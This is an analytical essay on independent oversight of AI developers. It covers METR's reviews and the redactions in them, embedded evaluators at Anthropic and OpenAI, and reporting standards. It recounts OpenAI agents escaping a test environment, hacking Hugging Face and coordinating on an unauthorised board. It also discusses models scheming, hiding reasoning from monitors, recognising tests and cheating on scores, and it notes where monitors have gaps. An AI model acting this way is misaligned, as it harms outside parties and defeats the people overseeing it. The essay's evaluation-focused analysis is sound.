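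METR did not do the same for every review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 risk report, METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal survey, and METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Other evaluators should include the same statement, because otherwise readers may assume that anyone who saw the private evidence also approved of keeping it private.

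A developer's feedback can change a report even if the developer removes very little. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

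Emphasis and tone affect what readers remember. METR had told readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol post that OpenAI's review had not changed the tone, so the Hugging Face report seems to have been more open to influence than the Sol post. Readers can judge this only because the evaluators disclosed the kinds of edits they made.

A developer's right to block or redact a review can also have little effect in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. Their fairly brief review was based entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less outside evidence to argue about.

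| Work | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact its own report for the public | METR saw the unredacted report, covered the redactions and published its disagreements |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently, but not block the public report | METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
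| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval, and block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | The review changed no conclusions |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | Feedback changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Block the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
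| AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

The rows don't show steady progress. Anthropic still had a right to block in October 2026, although METR had published the Frontier Risk Report months earlier without giving any company that right.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a system in which an evaluator's freedom to publish depends on its tier. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch story, describes the tiers as follows:

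| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio | Narrow tests | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, though Anthropic can remove information in narrowly defined categories |

Under the METR arrangement, six METR employees get Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, redactions can cover information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

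UA.News also reports that METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. This is an improvement because a developer that removes something for a bad reason risks having the evaluator say so, even though the evaluator can't reveal what was removed.

The lowest tier is the weak point because it lets Anthropic refuse permission to publish. Biology results can contain dangerous details, so it makes sense for Anthropic to read them before publication, but a right to redact those details would be enough. By refusing permission, Anthropic could also block a harmless sentence such as "the model helped novices more than its predecessor did", which may be the sentence the public most needs.

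Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. This is partly reasonable, because a new evaluator is more likely to make mistakes or reveal something by accident. But it also means an evaluator has to earn its independence from the company it evaluates. Anthropic could reduce this problem by setting a date or a number of reports after which its right to approve ends.

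### The redactions of November 2026

METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic did not follow these newer terms, because the work began earlier and separately. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

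METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

METR cited its approach to transparency in risk assessment, published on 14 October. Its terms with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It stated that the table and notes elsewhere in the report describe every redaction important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

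Mowshowitz and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* give examples of what readers got and what they did not:

| What METR published | What the redactions removed or limited |
|---|---|
| An estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| A finding that METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |
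| A summary of the kinds of data METR saw | The detailed description of those data |

The missing analysis of bottlenecks is especially unfortunate. METR said that its view of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. A second opinion would be most valuable for a finding like this, but outsiders have no way to give one.

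Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR conceded, in a passage that uncutnews.ch reprinted in German, that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal for such important questions. METR also acknowledged that its report was not transparent about the evidence.

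Before any redaction, Anthropic declined in a few cases to give METR information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. A report should list evidence that the evaluator never saw separately from redacted evidence, because only the redacted evidence influenced METR's conclusions.

METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and could compare the public version with a private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes an important difference between them. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of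 2 overall."

Anthropic's public version described the speed-up for one leading indicator as "less than two". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from numbers in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. An evaluator that sees both versions can catch this kind of problem even if it can't publish the private one.

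### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day METR published its report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that he is also the company's responsible scaling officer. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

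Brinsa objects that although METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. He argues that if AI models help to build their successors, oversight has to happen in the period between an internal advance and its disclosure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. He endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the full report.

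Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't usually make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Financial auditors can keep evidence private because they already share rules for interpreting it, but AI evaluators need to see one another's evidence to develop such rules.

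McCandlish's argument is strongest for methods. If Anthropic has found a better way to train models, publishing it would probably help competitors and do little for readers who only want to know how much risk they face. The argument is weaker for overall figures. A competitor can't copy a technique from the fact that progress doubled, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish that. More detailed figures, such as how much each part of the research process has improved, fall in between. Competitors could use them to decide where to look, but outsiders could also use them to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

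The defence does not justify keeping the evidence from everyone outside Anthropic and METR. A government body or a second evaluator could read the full report under similar confidentiality terms and state publicly whether it agrees with METR. This would create another opportunity for a leak, but the public would depend less on one group's judgement, and competitors would not get the roadmap that McCandlish fears.

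### Pay, access and the choice of evaluator

METR takes no payment from the companies and is funded by donations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens for the acceleration assessment, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Access to Anthropic's internal data probably matters more than the tokens. METR could raise money to buy tokens for a public model, but it could not buy access to internal data if a company stopped cooperating.

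Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, AI companies can control the access evaluators depend on, which gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR has confirmed that this can affect what it writes, as it admitted about the Frontier Risk Report. METR and Redwood also told readers of the Hugging Face report that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

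The dependence has not kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of low risk, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence given its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In November, METR criticised the wording of the August risk report. These cases show that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but readers can't tell how many criticisms it left out.

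An evaluator's independence matters more when readers can't see its evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to release. If the evaluator reports low risk for 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, a low-risk report should raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe to 90%. If the evaluator instead reports low risk for 40% of unsafe models because it wants to keep its access, the same report should raise that confidence to only about 69%. If the evidence were public, other experts could catch some of these mistakes.

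It isn't clear whether Anthropic would have wanted a high or low figure for its own acceleration. A high figure supports its chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow the industry down, and might impress investors before the share sale that KSL reports Anthropic was planning for later in November. But it also suggests that the company may have crossed one of its own thresholds. Readers therefore can't easily correct for any influence Anthropic had, because they don't know whether it would have raised or lowered the figure.

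Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. Anthropic picked Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. At the time, the two companies were still working out what Faculty would be allowed to see and how it would report. A developer could choose a lenient evaluator without paying it or editing its report, and readers of the report would find nothing suspicious in it.

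### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two sources familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced METR's new terms.

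Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not accurately characterise all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with had controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions.

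Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't verify what either company asked for on 5 October. Still, Anthropic confirmed that it can approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI's denial covered approval of the full text, so it doesn't rule out substantial redactions.

The companies also worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch evaluators as they work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could prevent leaks, but company staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and a ban on parallel work would make it harder to compare developers. If the ban covered a whole evaluation organisation, that organisation would also depend on one company for all its embedded work.

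More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but, according to Reuters, does not specify how it should work. For now, evaluators have to negotiate these conditions with each developer separately.

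### What a report can reveal about a secret

An evaluator can tell readers a lot about a redaction without giving away its content. It can state that something is missing, what kind of information it was, who asked for its removal, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether the evaluator agrees with the decision. METR's November assessment does well by this standard:

| What readers need to know | METR's November 2026 assessment |
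|---|---|
| Is anything missing? | Yes, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What kind of information? | A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss |
| Who removed it, and why? | Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers speed up |
| Does the conclusion depend on it? | Yes, significantly |
| Does the evaluator agree? | Not among the rights METR listed for this work, though its newer terms at Anthropic include it |

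The most important thing to tell readers about unpublished evidence is whether the conclusion depends on it. If removing a customer's name changes nothing, one sentence in the methods section is enough. If the conclusion would be different without the unpublished evidence, readers need to know this before they read it. METR gives this information in its first paragraph.

The evaluator should also mark each claim that relies on private evidence where it appears, because few readers will remember a general notice 50 pages later. METR tried to do this in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, for which Anthropic had supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews. It can also help to give two conclusions, one based only on the published evidence and one based on all of it, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust. Mowshowitz thinks METR implied that its private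 evidence made a stronger case than the public report does, but he would not have had to guess if METR had given two explicit conclusions.

Suppose that the developer of Alder 2, the hypothetical model from the previous section, removes two pages about how it trained the model to find software flaws. A hurried evaluator might write:

> We have removed some information for reasons of confidentiality.

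This is more useful:

> The developer removed two pages about Alder 2's cyber training because they could help competitors. Those pages led us to call the danger of attacks lasting longer than eight hours likely, whereas we would call it possible from the published evidence alone. We agree that the training method should stay private, but we think the developer could have let us publish how much it improved the model's results.

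A competitor would learn that the training worked, but not how to copy it. Even that could reveal too much if, for instance, the only promising method were widely known, because competitors could then infer where to spend their money. In that case, the evaluator could describe the missing evidence using a broader category, such as "information about training", and still state that its conclusion depends on that evidence.

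Some secrets also lose their value with time. A developer might object to publishing a training result this month but not in a year, when competitors have found the same method. The evaluator could ask for a date when both sides will reconsider each redaction, and publish that date. This would do little to help someone deciding now whether to trust the model, but researchers could eventually check whether the evaluator had judged the hidden evidence well.

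The evaluator needs to secure these rights before testing starts, while it can still decline the work. After weeks of work, it may accept a bad redaction to get the rest of the report published. If a developer won't let the evaluator disclose that a conclusion depends on missing evidence, the evaluator should leave that conclusion out.

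## Looking beyond the finished model

An evaluator can publish every detail of its tests on a finished model and still miss dangers that arose before it received the model. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for months. The risk from that use depends partly on what the developer rewarded in training, what it lets its AI agents do, and whether anyone would notice if an agent misbehaved.

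### What a final checkpoint can't show

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models. Its main worry is scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could help a scheming model look harmless in tests.

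Signs of scheming can also increase during training and then disappear from view, according to Apollo, as cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026). The model may stop writing out the relevant reasoning or learn to phrase it innocently. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator with only the last checkpoint gets a single figure, so it can't tell whether the model never thought about tests or stopped mentioning them.

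Asking the developer helps only if the developer knows the answer. METR asked OpenAI whether training had pushed GPT-5 to hide its reasoning. Anthropic has reported a technical error that made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. If METR had asked Anthropic the same question before Anthropic found the error, Anthropic could have given an honest but wrong answer.

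Evaluation before release can also miss how developers use models internally. Developers' own agents write code, run experiments and test other models, often with fewer restrictions than the public product. If a developer never releases a model, it may never undergo a predeployment evaluation.

### Testing the argument against the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

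The incident strongly supports the argument about internal use. The agents ran on internal models during OpenAI's own testing, so an evaluation just before public release would have come too late.

It also shows how much depends on the company. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But Charnock and colleagues note that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests involved. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the model, and the coverage figure would have falsely reassured them because it doesn't show whether the unmonitored traffic is harmless. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to such tests.

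The evidence about training is weaker. The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main goals was to understand how the test was scored. Earlier research had found that o3 became more focused on rewards during training, so training may have produced this goal. But the investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident alone doesn't show which training choices were responsible.

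Evaluation awareness fits this case worst. The agents were trying to find out how the test was scored, so they presumably knew it was a test, and they misbehaved anyway. Other models may still hide their faults by behaving well whenever they suspect a test.

The incident is also a reason to improve tests of finished models. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe problem in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, but the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outside evaluators can run a simulation like that if they think to include it.

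### What evaluators gain from working inside

Embedded evaluators can use the company's internal systems, question its staff and read its documents. Each source helps them check the others. For example, an evaluator might read in a policy that monitors cover every agent, hear from an engineer about an exception, and then run an agent to see whether the monitor detects it.

In March 2026, during a three-week exercise at Anthropic that was the first of this kind, METR found a flaw that made monitors much less likely to see some agent activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator sending prompts from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

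Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls and permissions for agents, model alignment | At least these three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
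| How long to stay | A fixed period, until the work is complete, continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | If continuous work isn't yet feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle them in advance, and require reasons for refusing any request |
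| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the assessment happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom to alert | Nobody formally, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if other measures fail |

They favour continuous work because developers' internal systems change constantly. Suppose an evaluator visits for three weeks in every 13-week quarter, and a two-week monitoring gap opens at a random time. The gap overlaps with the visit only if it opens during those three weeks or the two weeks before, a chance of 5 in 13, or about 38%. Good logs might let the evaluator find the gap later, but logs can be incomplete. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

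The quarterly reports would cover the scope, findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a reply stating which recommendations it planned to adopt. Even a quarterly report could easily predate the newest model. Anthropic, for example, introduced Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within three weeks of each other.

The case for embedded work is strongest for monitoring, where METR has shown that it can find real problems. In September, Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial that had covered security controls and permissions. They also acknowledge that an outsider would need about as much expertise as a senior researcher to judge whether today's alignment methods will work on future models.

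### Trying to prove a safety claim wrong

In November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors, or the controls on any of them.

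Apollo will try to verify or falsify four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The right-hand column gives an example of what would count against each one:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training tasks that rewarded the model for getting around its controls |
| Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion | A convincing case in a realistic test |
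| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A single attempt in the company's records |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Subversion that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning |

The claim about tests and attacks is the only one that outsiders with a finished model could test reasonably well. To check the others, Apollo needs training data, earlier checkpoints and records of internal use.

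The claim about internal use also depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record would mean very little if nobody could detect subversion. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that access to a model's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Even at the higher rate, a monitor would miss one in five attempts at subversion.

Stating the claims in advance makes it harder for either side to reinterpret an awkward result. Apollo can also say which claims it could not assess, and OpenAI has agreed not to redact findings simply because they are unfavourable. But a list of claims directs attention to dangers someone has already thought of. METR's pilot partly makes up for this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), METR will have room to decide what to investigate in one of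 its two assessments, and will use it to look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

The other two organisations have different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

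### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already tried a smaller arrangement at OpenAI, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and each organisation sent one researcher. Reuters reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used its devices, which never left the building.

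The evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and security. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

On 22 October, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Readers of the summary therefore learned about a version of the system that was at least three months old, with too little detail to judge how serious its problems had been.

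The pilot was still a success as an experiment in access. Two people found problems that OpenAI thought worth fixing, and the supervision and company devices gave OpenAI some protection against leaks. The pilot is much weaker as evidence that the monitoring now works, because the evaluators did not stay to test the fixes.

### The costs of being inside

Evaluators who work on site may overhear conversations or see systems that have nothing to do with their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting their access, giving them separate workspaces, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Senior American bank examiners, for example, can't take paid work for a year from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly. Working on site also avoids some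 of the risks of deep remote access, because attackers can steal credentials that an evaluator uses over the internet.

Closeness to the developer is harder to manage. Evaluators embedded with a developer's staff for months may adopt their assumptions or become reluctant to embarrass them. Regular review by colleagues who work elsewhere would help, but it can't remove a financial conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, already its business partner, for its embedded work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

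Qualified people are also scarce. When Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A small team may still be useful, since American nuclear plants can have as few as two resident inspectors each. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, and its inspectors have established rules to check. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is still unclear what counts as a good evaluation of AI agents.

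AI can do some of the reading, but it can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Embedded work may also take experienced people away from predeployment evaluations.

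Finally, developers choose their evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and decide which employees the team may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo speaks to. Security could justify vetting the evaluators, but it is a much weaker reason for letting a company choose whom they interview, since the company may leave out the employee with the most worrying information.

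Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI picked four good organisations, but he argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Both judgements seem right. A developer could address the shortfall by letting evaluators request access to any relevant employee and explaining each refusal in writing, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for other requests.

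### What testing before release still does

An embedded evaluator who has read every monitoring log may still not know whether the model can help a novice with a dangerous laboratory technique. Someone has to test the model to find out, and the best tester may be a biologist with no interest in OpenAI's internal software. Charnock and colleagues consider predeployment evaluations important and leave them out of their paper only because testers can usually run them through an API.

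Testing from outside also makes it easier to compare companies. An evaluator can run the same tasks on models from several developers, including ones that would never let it work inside the company. METR could evaluate DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without the companies' involvement. After a model's release, other researchers can repeat many of the tests, but they can't repeat an interview or inspect a confidential training record.

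A test of the final checkpoint can influence the release decision and may reveal a problem that appeared only late in training. Testing can continue after release. UK AISI has proposed new tests when a developer gives a model new tools or when outsiders discover better ways to draw out its abilities.

### Reporting on a company the evaluator didn't see

How much a predeployment report needs to say about the company depends on what the evaluator concludes. A conclusion that the model is too weak to carry out an attack holds even if the company's monitoring is poor. But a conclusion that a capable model is unlikely to cause harm inside the company may depend heavily on how the company trained the model and whether monitors would catch harmful behavior.

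The report should therefore state whether the evaluator examined:

- how long the developer had used the model internally, and what its agents could reach
- which internal activity the monitors covered, and who reviewed their warnings
- whether training might have rewarded deception or concealment
- how well the developer protected the model against theft.

For each item, the evaluator can use the same statuses as for any other untested area. For Alder 2, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, it could write:

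> We tested Alder 2 through an API and did not examine how the developer trained it, uses it internally or protects it from theft. The developer told us that its staff have used Alder 2 for three months and that monitors cover nearly all of the model's activity. We did not check these claims, and we don't know which activity the monitors miss. Our finding about attacks on company networks does not depend on them. We reach no conclusion about whether the developer's internal use of Alder 2 is safe.

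If embedded evaluators have recently examined the same company, the report can cite their work and give the dates and systems it covered. The report should also state whether Alder 2 was in use at the time, since monitors that caught an older model's misbehaviour may not catch a newer one's.

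## Checking a report against published standards and the law

Several groups have published lists of what an evaluation report should contain, and some governments now require developers to disclose some information about outside testing. No rule requires an evaluator to write a statement like the one about Alder 2's developer, but readers can use these lists and laws to find what a report leaves out.

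### Who wrote the standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list. The team of eight includes staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research group GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in chemistry and biology, though the team thinks it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber capabilities or AI self-improvement. It is meant for developers' system cards as well as outside evaluators' reports. STREAM scores how well a report describes its tests, not how good the tests were.

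*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, covers whole companies. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped write the proposals for their own field.

Developers wrote two of the documents. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its member companies do or have considered, and says these are not prescribed standards. OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 and hopes it will inform national and international standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that national institutes agree on shared methods and recognise trusted evidence.

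Two more documents come from governments. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guide to automated tests, which UK AISI says was the network's first best-practice document. The Canadian guidance from ISED is broader and shorter, and applies to developers' own tests as well as outside ones.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues summarise it as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and constraints on publication.

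None of these documents is legally binding on its own, so an evaluator has to follow one only if a contract, a customer or a law requires it.

### What the standards ask for

| Standard | Scope | Access | Methods | Limits | Withheld material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The threat model, and which results would rule a danger in or out | Exact version tested and safeguards active | Questions, grading, elicitation and human baseline | Uncertainty, disagreements, and evidence that would have changed the conclusion | An independent body sees the details and vouches for them |
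| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Risks covered, exclusions and the reasons for them | Shown by a level of assurance | Enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat key steps | The auditor's reservations | A public summary that the auditor confirms is fair |
| Frontier Model Forum | Little detail | The minimum necessary | Clear documentation | Openness about limitations and uncertainty | Protection of sensitive information |
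| International network | What the test measures and what it excludes | Version, provider, settings and safeguards | A record of each change made during elicitation | Uncertainty and signs of evaluation awareness | Private test questions where possible |
| ISED | The purpose and the kind of use the results apply to | Version and settings | Metrics, data and how people checked automated grading | Confidence intervals, sources of error and conflicts of interest | Different detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer |
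| OpenAI's playbook | The claim and what the tasks involve | System, tools, safeguards and budget | Harness and elicitation | Checks for cheating, refusals, sandbagging and faulty tasks | Omissions for security or confidentiality |

The standards agree most on methods. All of them call for an evaluator to explain how it tested the model, and most call for the exact version and settings. They agree much less on what an evaluator should disclose about who controls the report. Neither of the developers' documents calls for disclosure of payments or of the developer's rights over the text, and neither does STREAM, although it covers methods in the most detail. A report could do well on STREAM without disclosing that the developer had edited it.

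Readers who care about this need ISED's guidance, AEF-1 or *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Audit Cards* proposes a card that describes who did the evaluation, its scope and methods, the resources available, how the evaluators protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing reports they examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access.

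Brundage and colleagues go furthest on access, by tying it to how much confidence a conclusion deserves. An audit at their lowest level, AAL-1, usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, turn filters on and off and read some internal documents, but mostly relies on what the company says. Such an audit can detect glaring problems, but not deliberate concealment or abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. AAL-2 takes months and adds interviews across the company, partial access to the model's internal workings and a check that the model under test is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

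By this measure, METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 were at or below the bottom of AAL-1. Its 11 weeks at Anthropic looked more like AAL-2, since METR interviewed staff and saw a lot of internal data. Labeling each piece of work with its level would stop readers from treating the two as equally strong.

OpenAI's playbook has the most useful guidance on budgets. It cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was only a lower bound on what the model could do. The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success when a model can try repeatedly. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average, which cost $2,500. A reader who saw only the 2% success rate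 might not realize that many criminals could afford the attack.

The playbook also gives a good reason to report how cheating changed a score. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and removed those that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Like METR, the network wants evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This makes a small test much less precise. If a model gets 80% right on 100 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. With the same score on only 25 of those questions, it is about 16. The network notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with a small test should report how it split the questions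 and accept a wide interval.

STREAM has the best solution for material that an evaluator can't publish. The developer or evaluator gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

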